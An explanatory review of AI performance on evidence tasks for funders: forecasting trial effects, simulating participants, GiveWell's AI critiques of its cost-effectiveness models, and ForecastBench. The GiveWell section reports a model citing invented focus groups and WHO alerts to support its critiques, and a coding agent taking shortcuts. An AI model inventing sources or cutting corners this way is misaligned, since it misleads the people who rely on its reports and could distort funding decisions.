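There is good evidence of a gap, but much less evidence that it is growing. To show growth, researchers would have to measure both kinds of task repeatedly, and the shadow evaluations cover a single period. The little evidence on change suggests that open-ended work is improving too. In trial runs without extended reasoning, Opus 4.8 wrote papers so poor that the team didn't send them to the graders.

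As evidence that agents don't learn from failure, Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which leading models failed to get better at a complex board game even after 30 attempts. That evidence is now out of date, because Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 improved substantially over ten games. But stronger models still fall short on some ordinary professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the organisation sets for its employees.

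## Predicting what an intervention will do: forecasts of trial results

An agent that can't yet run a good study may still be able to predict the results of someone else's. This would help funders, who often have to decide before anyone has run a trial. Unlike a systematic review, which can only summarise finished trials, a forecast can anticipate the result of one that is still running. Forecasts are also easier to score than most open-ended reasoning, because they can eventually be compared with the trial's numerical result.

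Early results were encouraging. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Across 476 treatment effects, the simulated and real effects correlated at 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. *The AI interviewer* reviews two other projects. Chen and colleagues reported about 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments in economics. Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of people and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another.

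Predicted effects can correlate highly with real ones and still be the wrong size. If three programmes raise test scores by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is double the real effect. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues point out in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) that models may exaggerate effects even when they recover the main ones. In addition, most of the evidence comes from online experiments in which people read a text and report an attitude.

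### One question, from registration to score

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) set a harder test. Economists often register a trial publicly, describing the treatment, the outcomes and sometimes a full plan of analysis. Vivalt gave such registrations to six models from OpenAI and Anthropic and had them forecast effect sizes that researchers first published in 2026, after the models' training cut-offs. The trials' subjects included AI tutoring, property tax appeals, savings in Kenya and HIV medication.

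One trial took place in an online shop. Rodemeier (2020), in *Study on Nonlinear Pricing*, registered a plan to randomly divide about 500,000 visitors into 13 groups. A control group got no discount, and four groups saw an offer of 10% or 15% off everything. The other eight saw the same discounts with a minimum order of €99 or €199, and the minimum appeared either on the banner or only after a click.

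Claude Opus 5 turned each registration into forecasting questions and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them, both without seeing the published results. For the shop, one question passed all the later checks. It asked for the difference, in percentage points, between the share of visitors who bought something in the eight minimum-order groups combined and the share in the control group. The forecasting models read the registration and the question and, without web access or other tools, gave an average forecast and a range. Vivalt then matched the question to a result in the published paper, and each match was reviewed without access to the forecasts.

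The last step converts the forecast and the result to SD units. Rodemeier expected about 9,000 purchases, or 1.8% of visitors. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), here √(0.018 × 0.982) = 0.133. Suppose a model forecasts a rise of 0.3 percentage points and the trial finds 0.1. Dividing by 0.133 gives 0.023 and 0.008 SD, so the error is 0.015 SD and the squared error is about 0.0002. This would be one of the better forecasts in such a study, although the shop would have expected 17% more purchases and got 6% more.

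The trial's main finding, reported in *Nonlinear Pricing and Revealed Salience* (Gennaioli, Rodemeier and Sun, 2026), was that a minimum order made purchases cluster at the threshold, but no more people spent above it than with a plain discount. Even a perfect forecast of how many visitors would buy something could not have revealed this.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The models wrote 14,103 questions about 39 papers, but most of the questions had no matching number in the published results. After Vivalt removed loose matches and results that could not be converted to standard deviations, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, has a training cut-off at the end of April 2026, so its score covers only the 862 questions from the 21 papers published since May.

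On those questions, GPT-6 Astra's median absolute error was 0.053 SD. The table gives the mean squared error. To calculate it, Vivalt averaged the errors within each paper, then weighted all papers equally. Otherwise, a Brazilian study of newspaper subscriptions, with 319 questions, would have counted 319 times as much as the online shop study, which had one.

| Forecast, 862 questions from 21 papers | Mean squared error |
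|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 (same score) | 0.0226 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| Mean effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| No effect | 0.0400 |

GPT-6 Astra's squared error is about 39% lower than that of predicting the other papers' mean effect (1 − 0.0213/0.0348) and about 47% lower than that of predicting no effect (1 − 0.0213/0.0400). Squaring makes these reductions look larger. The square roots of the three errors are 0.146, 0.187 and 0.200 SD, which give reductions of 22% and 27%.

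On the 21 papers that both models forecast, GPT-6 Astra did only slightly better than GPT-5.5. Their overall scores, 0.0213 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.0323 for GPT-5.5 (lower is better), aren't comparable because GPT-5.5's score covers all 36 papers. The full set includes papers from early 2026 that reported larger effects, so predicting no effect also scored much worse on it, at 0.0856.

Some of the measured error comes from the trials themselves. The result of a trial of limited size is the true effect plus some chance variation, so even a forecaster who knew the true effect would not predict the result exactly. Vivalt could subtract this variation for 538 questions. GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error on them fell from 0.0236 to 0.0145, so almost two fifths of the apparent error was chance variation in the results. After the same correction, predicting the other papers' mean gave an error of 0.0323,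 more than twice the model's.

The forecasts were also fairly well calibrated. When GPT-6 Astra forecast an effect 0.10 SD larger, the reported effect was on average 0.086 SD larger. Vivalt asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges from five of the models contained it 75% to 83% of the time, and those from GPT-5.1, the oldest model, 65% of the time. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors, so they gave some indication of which results were hard to predict. Vivalt suggests running trials where the models are most uncertain, particularly if the answer could change a policy.

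### Leaks, pilots and the missing human forecasters

Contamination is a serious risk when the trials are already over, because a model may have seen their outcomes in training. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tested whether models could predict which large cancer trials would finish and which would stop early. Given one trial of each kind, GPT-5.5 ranked the two correctly about 84% of the time on the main test set, but 65% of the time on trials resolved after its training cut-off. Guessing would give 50%. The drop is what we would expect if the model remembered some of the earlier outcomes, although the later trials may have been harder to predict.

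Vivalt took more precautions against leaked results than most researchers who test models on forecasts. Vivalt excluded a paper if any result from its trial had become public before the cut-off, even in a seminar abstract or a remark to a journalist. The models also had to report any result they recalled. They recalled none from the 39 papers, but they did recognise results from some of the excluded papers. Vivalt also removed the most accurately forecast papers one at a time, up to about half of the sample. On the remaining papers, the models' forecasts were still more accurate than using the mean effect of the other papers, so a few leaked results can't explain their advantage.

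A few papers with very large errors account for most of the average error. Dropping any one paper leaves GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error between 0.018 and 0.022, so no single paper determines the result. But the score is still based on only 21 papers, however many questions come from each.

Researchers can also edit a registration after the trial, and the edit may hint at the results. The change log for the online shop's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Nonlinear Pricing and Revealed Salience* (2026), shows that the researchers changed the title in June 2026 and added the distribution of basket values as an outcome. Vivalt's models read this later version. It contains no results and helps little with the question about purchases, but a reader could guess from it what the researchers had found interesting. Vivalt acknowledges that the safeguards can't fully exclude revisions influenced by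 results.

Some plans legitimately included pilot results. For example, the plan for a study of racial discrimination in nursing-home admissions reported differences of 11 to 20 percentage points in an earlier round. Three of the 21 papers had such pilots, and those three supplied 611 of the 862 questions. GPT-6 Astra did more than repeat pilot results, because with those papers excluded its error was still about two fifths lower than the error from predicting the other papers' mean.

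Vivalt did not ask people to forecast the same results, so we can't say whether the models would beat an economist. An earlier study, *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025), analysed 53,298 human predictions about 100 projects. People overestimated effects on average, though the average forecast was quite informative. More confident people tended to be less accurate, the opposite of what Vivalt found for the models' ranges. But the two studies cover different projects, and the later study's sample favours trials with detailed plans, which may be easier to forecast.

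The two simple baselines are also undemanding. Predicting the effect of an HIV programme from the average of trials on tax appeals and school tutoring requires no knowledge of HIV. A more demanding baseline would average earlier trials of the same intervention. Vivalt tested this on an older collection of studies, predicting each study's result from the others on the same intervention and outcome. The mean squared error was 0.095, or 0.035 after rescaling to match the smaller effects in the 21 recent papers. GPT-6 Astra's error of 0.021 is lower, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12), and the two methods were tested on different studies.

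### Hiding the drug

A model can predict a trial's result fairly well without considering the treatment. If it knows that few patients with a certain bowel disease recover on a placebo, and that new drugs for it usually do somewhat better, it can make a reasonable guess for any new drug. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026) measured how much of a model's accuracy comes from such background knowledge.

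Koyun collected 9,996 comparisons between a treatment and a control group from 7,207 completed trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register. The main test used 878 comparisons with yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient recovered, from trials that posted results in 2023 or later. A model predicted the difference between the two groups from the trial's protocol, then predicted it again with the treatment's name and description removed from the protocol.

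Koyun calls the improvement from knowing the treatment "interventional skill" and defines it as 1 − (mean squared error with the treatment shown) / (mean squared error with the treatment hidden). It is zero if showing the treatment does not change the error. In the table, the baseline forecast is the average effect in earlier trials.

| System | Baseline error removed, treatment hidden | Baseline error removed, treatment shown | Interventional skill (95% interval) |
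|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 57% | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 40% | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.15) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 35% | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) |
| Conventional program trained on earlier trials | 30% | 21% | −0.12 (−0.21 to −0.05) |

Claude Sonnet 5's error was 43% of the baseline's when it was shown the treatment and 54% when the treatment was hidden, so knowing the treatment cut its error by about a fifth. Even a perfect forecaster would reach a skill of only about 0.82, because the trials' results are noisy. The conventional program had apparently learned nothing useful about treatments, and their descriptions only added noise. Its accuracy alone would still have suggested that it could predict the effects of drugs.

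Comparing predictions made with and without the treatment description is a better test of reasoning than accuracy, because a prediction that stays the same when the treatment is removed can't depend on reasoning about it, however accurate the prediction is. Vivalt's study didn't make this comparison, so its models may have reasoned about how a programme would change behaviour, or they may have relied on the fact that some kinds of outcome usually change more than others. Hiding the treatments in the same registrations would help to distinguish these explanations.

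Koyun also ran two tests that changed the treatment. The first swapped the two groups, and Claude Sonnet 5's prediction changed sign in 86% of the comparisons where it had predicted a noticeable effect, compared with 7% for the conventional program. The second replaced the real treatment with an unrelated drug, such as a hay fever tablet in a heart trial. Sonnet 5 then predicted smaller benefits, and its forecasts were worse than when no drug was named, so it was responding to what the named drug does. Both tests used a fuller prompt, including descriptions that were posted with the results and sometimes hinted at the outcome.

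With the drug's name hidden, Claude Haiku 4.5 could still guess the class of drug from the remaining text 45% of the time and the exact drug 21% of the time, compared with 2% and 1% by chance. The forecasts made with the treatment hidden may therefore reflect some knowledge of it, in which case a skill of 0.20 understates how much knowing the treatment helps.

A model that remembers a trial's result will do better when it sees the drug's name, and its prediction will change sign when the groups are swapped. Claude Sonnet 5's training data run to January 2026, so none of these trials is a clean test of it. Llama's training ended in 2023, and its skill was 0.01 on 217 comparisons from later trials, against 0.10 on the rest. With so few trials, the interval around 0.01 runs from −0.10 to 0.12, so Koyun can neither confirm nor rule out memorisation. The hidden-drug test can show that a prediction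 depends on the treatment, but telling reasoning from recall also requires trials that finish after the model's training ends.

The models' predicted ranges were much too narrow. Claude Sonnet 5's 90% ranges contained the result only 70% of the time, and the smaller models' ranges did so less often. Errors in the data can also make a model look more skilled than it is. In Koyun's first version, 19 of 100 sampled comparisons had mismatched groups, such as two doses of the same drug. After the repairs, Sonnet 5's skill with the fuller prompt fell from 0.39 to 0.27.

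### Simulated participants in Ghana and Sweden

Researchers can have a model play each participant and compare the simulated groups, instead of asking it for the effect directly. They often judge these simulations by how closely the responses resemble real people's. Li and Ji (2026) point out that nobody knew whether simulations with more realistic responses also give more accurate treatment effects.

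Batistoni and colleagues tested five models on two completed trials of ways to encourage COVID-19 vaccination. In Sweden, the treatments included a payment of 200 kronor and several kinds of message. In rural Ghana, villages received a health message or one of two cash incentives. The researchers could check official records to see who had been vaccinated. They gave the models each participant's profile and assigned treatment, and asked for the probability of vaccination.

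The team used GPT-4o as released and four versions of each of four smaller open models. The first version had no extra training. The second was trained on 87,680 records of related experiments and surveys, the third on a pilot made up of a fifth of the trial, and the fourth on the related records and then the pilot. The team tested every model on a separate 60% of each trial.

Without the pilot, most of the simulations were poor. Simulated vaccination rates were off by as much as 75 percentage points. The Swedish payment raised vaccination by 4.7 points in the test sample, but the four models trained on related studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. The two apparent successes were GPT-4o on the Swedish payment and Qwen3 32B on the Ghanaian trial, but both models' training data could have included the published results.

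Training on the pilot made the simulations look far better, as the results on the study's four measures show.

| Measure, after training on the pilot only | Sweden | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Error in treatment effects (root mean square) | 2.3 to 3.0 points | 6.1 to 13.3 points |
| Same error if we predict no effect | 2.3 points | 10.2 points |
| Group vaccination rates within sampling error | 83% | 69% |
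| Accuracy for individuals, compared with predicting the group's rate | 15% to 17% less error | Worse |
| Gain in precision when added to real data | Equal to 6% to 15% more participants | None detectable |

The models matched most groups' vaccination rates because they had copied them from the pilot, including its chance errors. In Ghana, where whole villages tended to vaccinate or not, the models learned which pilot villages had high rates, which was almost no help in predicting rates in other villages. Their estimates of treatment effects were no more reliable than a forecast of no effect. The trials are too small to rule out that the models learned something about the treatments, since chance alone could produce errors of up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana.

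The models did have some success predicting outcomes for individuals in Sweden, where the questionnaire included four items on attitudes to vaccines. But a simple regression using the same four items did about as well and gave nearly the same gain in precision.

Adding model predictions to real data is still safer than replacing participants with models, because researchers can measure the model's errors on real people and correct for them. Ruan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?*, proved that their version of this method converges on the right answer in large trials even when the predictions are biased. They expect it to help most when participants have written free text, which a regression can't easily use. Batistoni's team had only tables of answers. They found that in Ghana, spreading the same number of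 measured participants over more villages would have cut the standard error by 31% to 41%, far more than any model did.

These poor results are compatible with Vivalt's. GPT-4o and the open models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and they had to predict individual behaviour, which depends on many things missing from a questionnaire. Vivalt's models could estimate the average effect directly and draw on what they knew of similar trials. Two vaccination trials are also a narrow sample. Nobody has yet compared predicting individual behaviour with estimating average effects directly, using the same recent model and the same trials.

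### How large, which one, and whether to act

Vivalt's study gives the best evidence on how well models predict the size of an effect. Recent models do much better than naive guesses across a range of economic trials, but their median error of 0.05 SD can still be too large for some decisions. Suppose 5% of children in a district die before the age of five, and a funder hopes that chlorinated water will reduce deaths by 23%, the estimate from earlier trials. That is a fall of 1.15 percentage points, or 0.053 SD, so the median error would be about as large as the effect. Models may make smaller errors on rare outcomes like this one, but a funder would need evidence from such outcomes before relying on their forecasts.

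To choose the best of several interventions, a model needs to rank their effects correctly more than it needs to estimate their sizes accurately. Vivalt scored each effect separately and did not measure how often a model picks the best option. Suppose two programmes would produce effects of 0.10 and 0.05 SD, and the forecast errors are independent and normally distributed, with a median size of 0.053 SD. A model would then rank the two programmes in the wrong order about a third of the time. If it makes similar errors about both, as it might for two versions of the same payment, the errors partly cancel and it will do better.

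The order also depends on the funder's attitude to risk. Vivalt used the models' forecasts to select the top tenth of effects, first by the average forecast and then by the optimistic end of the forecast range. Switching methods changed 21% to 40% of the selections. A funder that can run a small trial first may reasonably prefer the optimistic end, because it can drop any intervention that does poorly in the trial.

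Batistoni's results offer a small test of whether models can pick the best treatment. Three of the four models trained only on the pilot gave the highest estimate in each country to the treatment that did worst in the test sample, which was sending no reminders in Sweden and the health message in Ghana. When the models learned from related studies before the pilot, all four correctly ranked the payment highest in Sweden and the low cash incentive highest in Ghana. These rankings are more encouraging than the models' errors in effect size. But many of the observed differences between treatments could be due to chance, so two trials can't establish that the models are good at choosing.

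None of these studies tests whether models can judge if an intervention is worth carrying out. Suppose 70 of every 100 people would get vaccinated anyway, and a payment of 200 kronor persuades another 5. The government pays all 75, which costs 15,000 kronor, or 3,000 for each extra vaccination. If the payment persuades only 2 people, each extra vaccination costs 7,200 kronor. An official with an accurate forecast of the effect still has to decide what an extra vaccination is worth and what else the money could do.

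An intervention's effect may also change in a new place, which is as much a problem for forecasts as for systematic reviews. Vivalt's models forecast the result of each trial as registered, with a known population and people paid to deliver the programme. A model can also forecast the effect in another country, but researchers can't score that forecast without a trial there.

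## Criticising the case for an intervention: GiveWell's experiment

A funder that has already made the case for a programme can also ask a model to look for weaknesses in it. A good critic has to find a doubtful premise or a missing consideration and explain why it would change the decision. This is less work than writing the whole case, which Ought once hoped Elicit's users would learn to do. The critic can be wrong most of the time and still be useful if staff can quickly dismiss the bad criticisms. GiveWell tried this in 2025 as a form of red teaming, in which an organisation looks for ways its own work could be wrong.

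### What a cost-effectiveness model contains

GiveWell (2026) reports directing $427 million to programmes in 32 countries in its 2025 reporting year. According to GiveWell's *How We're Searching for the Best Ways to Help in 2026* (2026), it has 60 researchers and aims to grant at least $500 million this year. To compare programmes as different as bed nets and clean water, GiveWell builds a cost-effectiveness model for each, a spreadsheet that estimates how much good a grant does per dollar.

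Suppose a water programme costs $300,000 and serves 100,000 young children, of whom 1% would otherwise die within a year. Chlorination cuts deaths by 20% among children who drink the treated water, and 30% of them do. The programme then prevents 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 60 deaths, at a cost of $5,000 per death prevented. If the researchers think the trials took place in more favourable conditions than the programme's and reduce the effect by a quarter, their estimate falls to 45 deaths, at about $6,700 each.

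GiveWell's real models contain many more adjustments. *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023), an outside critique, describes a "plausibility cap" in the water model. If the trials imply a larger fall in deaths than is plausible given indirect evidence, GiveWell uses the cap instead.

The final figure compares the programme with giving the same money to poor households in cash. GiveWell's *Lookback* on the chlorine dispenser grant lowered this figure from 7 to 5 times as cost-effective as cash, mainly because new data suggested that fewer people in Kenya were using the dispensers. A critique is useful if it could move the figure by a similar amount.

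### How the model produced its critiques

GiveWell first gave a model a published report and asked for criticisms. Many of these repeated points already in the report, raised academic issues that didn't affect the estimate, or exaggerated speculative risks. Between May and September 2025 its staff developed a longer procedure, described in GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025):

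1. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5 Pro searches the academic literature and writes a summary of 15 to 20 pages.
2. A researcher gives a model this summary, GiveWell's published report, and internal material such as grant approvals and transcripts of calls with experts.
3. The model lists 20 to 30 possible critiques without filtering them.
4. It checks whether the report already covers each one, estimates how much each could affect cost-effectiveness, and selects the best 15.
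5. Researchers who know the programme decide which critiques to investigate.

GiveWell also asks the model what people in the community would say about why the programme won't work. It developed its instructions by trial and error and doesn't know which parts help. It also tried Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the critiques, but found ChatGPT 5 Pro the most consistently useful. Each report took about 75 minutes of human time, 15 to set up and an hour to review the results.

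### Results in six programme areas

| Programme | Critiques generated | Worth investigating | Of these, new to GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | About 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Treatment of acute malnutrition | About 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening and treatment | About 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria vaccines | About 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | Three separate runs, total not given | 3 | 0 |
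| Insecticide-treated bed nets | About 15 | 3 | 1 |

In the five areas with a count, GiveWell staff wanted to investigate 14 of about 85 critiques (16%). This agrees with GiveWell's overall estimate that about 85% of the critiques were unlikely to affect its conclusions or rested on misunderstandings. Only 6 critiques (7%) were both useful and new. By December 2025, staff guessed that about 30% of critiques from newer models were relevant, but they had not retested systematically.

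These percentages depend on quick judgements by people reviewing criticism of their own organisation's work. An hour for 15 critiques allows four minutes each, so they may have dismissed some good ones. They may also have been too generous, since a critique can be "worth investigating" and still be wrong.

The low success rate matters less because the procedure is quick. If every area took the standard 75 minutes, GiveWell spent about seven and a half hours to get 17 leads, including 6 new ones. One reader of GiveWell's forum post asked whether researchers could have used that time better by reading the literature themselves. GiveWell had not compared the two rigorously, but Brendan Phillips, one of its researchers, thought the method was worthwhile for syphilis but not for bed nets, which GiveWell had already studied closely. The literature search on syphilis found studies that GiveWell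 had missed, although its staff later found others that the search had missed.

Human red teaming takes much longer but has found more serious problems. In 2023 GiveWell's staff examined its four top charities and found 4 mistakes and 10 areas that needed more work. *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (Clark, 2025) reports that GiveWell expected these findings to lead to $5 million to $40 million in grants it would not otherwise have made, and to rule out a similar amount, out of about $325 million. GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* describes one finding about "indirect deaths", which are deaths a programme prevents that nobody would attribute to the disease it targets. GiveWell assumed 0.75 of these for bed nets and seasonal malaria medicine but more than 2 for water chlorination, and had not checked whether the difference was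 plausible. A model that receives the documents for one programme at a time would have little chance of detecting this difference.

### Two useful critiques

GiveWell estimated the benefit of malnutrition treatment partly by comparing children's weights when they entered and left a programme. The AI critique pointed out that the comparison could overstate the benefit because of regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually low measurement to be followed by one closer to normal.

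Suppose a programme admits children whose weight for their height is at least 3 SD below normal. A child who usually measures −2.8 may measure −3.1 when dehydrated, join the programme, and return to −2.8 without any treatment. If the average child with this pattern enters at −3.1 and leaves at −1.6, the programme appears to have added 1.5 SD. But 0.3 of that would have happened anyway, so the programme added 1.2 SD and the estimate is 25% too high.

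GiveWell agreed that its estimates were probably inflated for this reason and is looking for other ways to model the treatment. The critique is strong because a reader can check every step against the way the programme weighs children, without trusting the language model's sources. Regression to the mean is a textbook problem, so the language model may only have recognised a familiar pattern, but GiveWell hadn't considered it here. The critique shows the direction of the error but not its size. GiveWell may even have underestimated the total benefit, because it doesn't count the antibiotics, micronutrients and referrals to doctors that the children also receive.

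The bed net critique needed more work from the staff. It suggested that better housing might explain part of the fall in malaria that people attribute to nets. This would be a serious problem for an estimate based on the fall in malaria over time, but less so for a randomised trial, because housing should improve about equally in villages with and without nets. GiveWell takes many of its figures from a review of such trials.

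However, 18 of the 23 studies in that review date from before 2000, and GiveWell's staff could not tell whether nets would work better or worse in today's houses. In a poor house, a net might cut bites from 12 a night to 3, preventing nine. In a better house, it might cut them from 3 to none, preventing only three but giving complete protection. Mosquito species have also changed, and electric light keeps people up later, outside their nets. The staff therefore replaced a doubtful claim about past declines with a better question, how far old trials apply today. GiveWell now plans to review whether its general adjustment for differences from the trials is large enough.

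### A reasonable concern with an invented source

One of the water critiques was that free chlorine dispensers could make local officials less willing to pay for piped water. The model cited "Kenya and Malawi focus groups from 2024" as evidence. When GiveWell's staff asked for details, the model could not support the claim, and the staff found no such focus groups in a quick search.

The concern is still plausible. Officials have limited budgets and may prioritise villages with no clean water. GiveWell thinks that delaying piped water by even two years could substantially harm people's welfare, so it plans to ask officials and experts whether the dispensers might do this. But without the focus groups, the critique contains no evidence that such delays are common. The invented source could have led a reviewer to treat a possible effect as established or, if the reviewer discovered the invention,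 to dismiss the concern altogether.

The model's critiques of syphilis treatment cited World Health Organization alerts about penicillin that staff believe it also invented. A reader complained that another useful critique, about muddy floodwater making chlorine less effective, came with no sources. Phillips replied that asking for many citations at the start had produced worse critiques, so staff requested sources only for the ones they found credible. This saves time, but if a critique sounds implausible without its evidence, staff may never ask for that evidence.

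### Why the numerical estimates were unreliable

The model often attached a figure to its critique, such as "could reduce cost-effectiveness by 15-25%", without a solid basis. GiveWell suspects this happened because the AI tools could not work with its spreadsheets. According to Phillips, the most complex have more than 1,500 lines and ten or more sheets. Phillips tried to have Anthropic's coding agent convert them, but the attempts failed because the agent took shortcuts or ran out of room for the material.

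Without the spreadsheet, a critic can estimate an error correctly and still not know how much it changes the final figure. Suppose the water trials imply a 12% fall in deaths, the plausibility cap is 8%, and a critic shows that the tr
ials should imply a fall of only 10%. The estimate from the trials drops by a sixth, but GiveWell's figure stays the same because the model was already using 8%. If the cap were 11%, the same correction would lower the figure by about 9%. It is much easier to learn how the parts of the model fit together by changing a cell than by reading a description.

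### Known flaws as a control

Of the 17 critiques that staff wanted to investigate, 11 matched concerns they already had but had left out of the material given to the model. These 11 gave staff no new leads, but they are some of the best evidence that the model can find real problems. Staff had reached the same concerns independently, so they were not simply persuaded by a fluent argument, and they were less likely to dismiss a valid point because it was unfamiliar.

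Contamination could weaken this evidence, because a model might repeat concerns that GiveWell had published elsewhere. When a reader raised this possibility, Phillips replied that the concerns did not appear in GiveWell's public writings on those topics either. The model could still have found some of them in the wider literature. For example, guidelines on drinking water discuss the harmful by-products of chlorination, which were one of the 11 concerns. Connecting known research to GiveWell's case is useful, but it requires less reasoning than discovering a flaw in the argument.

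The review of the programme that gives children malaria medicine during the rainy season came closest to a planned test of the model. Another GiveWell team spent several weeks looking for problems in the programme's monitoring, delivery and costs, while the model looked for them separately. The model questioned whether parents give the second and third daily doses at home, and suggested testing dried blood samples instead of relying on parents' reports. GiveWell was funding this testing in Burkina Faso by August 2026. Staff had already identified the problem, so we can't credit the model with that decision, but it did suggest a check that GiveWell considered worth funding.

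GiveWell did not publish how many known flaws the model failed to mention, so we can't calculate its sensitivity. Finding 11 concerns would be impressive if staff had a list of 15, but much less so if they had 60. A more rigorous test would finalize the list before running the model and have someone who hadn't seen the run decide which critiques matched. Even then, someone would have to investigate each critique that matched nothing on the list to find out whether it was a mistake or a real flaw that staff had missed.

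### Was the workflow at fault?

Tsondo (2026), in *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem*, argues that GiveWell got poor results because it asked a single model to do everything. Tsondo, who works as an "AI architect", built a system that divides the work among several agents. One agent splits the programme into topics, and others each investigate one topic, with notes on what GiveWell's model already includes. Another agent then looks for evidence for each critique, another runs code on GiveWell's spreadsheet to see how much the critique could change the result, and two more debate whether the critique holds. A final agent writes up the critiques that remain. The run on water chlorination cost about $30.

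These changes address real weaknesses. An agent that has to find a source for someone else's claim may catch an invented focus group, and running the spreadsheet gives a better-grounded percentage than guessing. Tsondo reports no invented citations and initially counted 28 of 31 water critiques (90%) as useful. In a later comment, Tsondo gives rates of 84% for water, 100% for bed nets and 82% for seasonal malaria medicine, compared with GiveWell's 15% to 30%.

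However, the system's own agents rated these critiques, not GiveWell's staff, and a critique counted as useful if it passed their checks. Tsondo acknowledges that the checks may be too permissive. Suppose only 15% of critiques are useful, and a model screens them as leniently as the models in *SoundnessBench* judged research proposals, approving 92% of the sound ones and 74% of the unsound ones. It would pass 77% of the critiques, but only 18% of those would be useful. A high pass rate is therefore weak evidence that GiveWell would find more of them worth investigating.

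For example, one of the four water findings that the system rated "critical" was about *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that resists chlorine. GiveWell's AI output had included this point, but staff did not list it among the four critiques worth pursuing. That may have been reasonable, because the trials measured deaths among children who could also catch the parasite, so the estimated benefit already reflects chlorine's failure to kill it. The critique would matter more if the parasite were more common in the places GiveWell funds than in the trials.

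Tsondo also found that all three cost-effectiveness models hold constant things that change over time, such as how many people keep using chlorine. Tsondo concedes that this may be either a flaw or a deliberate simplification. GiveWell's human red team had already criticised its models for being too complex.

The comparison can't establish that the workflow caused the difference in results, either. Tsondo's agents ran on Claude and had access to GiveWell's published critiques, while the GiveWell output came from ChatGPT. Tsondo believes any decent model would have produced the same result, but did not report testing this. A fair test would run the same model in both workflows and have GiveWell's staff rate the critiques without knowing which workflow produced them. Rating Tsondo's 31 water critiques and GiveWell's 15 would take about three hours at four minutes each.

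### GiveWell's results in 2026

GiveWell has since moved towards Tsondo's approach. In January it had expected little benefit from several agents, but Phillips later told Tsondo, without giving figures, that GiveWell had built a multi-agent system that performed better than its published method. Most of the system's agents act as different kinds of critic, and others check the quality of the results.

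After the January write-up, Phillips also predicted that a quick AI critique would be worthwhile in almost all programme areas by the end of 2026. Progress seems to have been slower. In a podcast recorded in August, GiveWell reported "more limited success" with critiques than with using AI to find errors in its cost-effectiveness models. GiveWell developed an AI model that catches errors staff used to look for by hand, though a person still oversees it. The difference in success is unsurprising, because a reviewer can check a formula far more easily than a claim that free dispensers delay piped water.

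## Long-range forecasts: ForecastBench and questions that cannot yet be scored

GiveWell's critics look for flaws in the current case for a programme. A funder may also want to know what its choice will mean in twenty years, but nobody can check the answer until then. Researchers can check a model's forecasts of nearer events and ask how strongly a good record on those suggests that its distant forecasts will be accurate.

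The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the main comparison of AI and human forecasters (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). Software keeps generating new questions about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have memorised the answers.

### How the scoring works

Forecasters give a probability for each of the 500 questions in a round. Half are market questions, taken from sites where people bet on or forecast events, such as Polymarket and Metaculus. One example is "Will Messi score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup?" The other half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and public data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. Most forecasters also see the market's price for each market question, which is ten days old by the time forecasts are due.

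The people and the AI systems answered different questions, so their raw Brier scores (mean squared errors, where lower is better) aren't comparable. The institute adjusts for difficulty, which it measures on market questions by the market's squared error. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) traces the calculation for the human forecasters. On their 57 resolved market questions, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, a difference of 0.0173 in their favor. The institute subtracts this difference from the market's average error over all questions, 0.0769, to get 0.0596. It then converts the result to a "Brier Index", 100 × (1 − √0.0596) = 75.6. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always answers 50% scores 50 before any adjustment.

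As a side effect, a score can change even when the forecasts stay the same. The same human forecasts scored 80.3 in April 2026 and 75.6 in August because the market's average error had risen. Scores from different months therefore can't be compared.

### Likely parity with a baseline from 2024

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news, has several models forecast, and has another model weigh their reasoning. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the measured one 41% of the time. For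 the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%.

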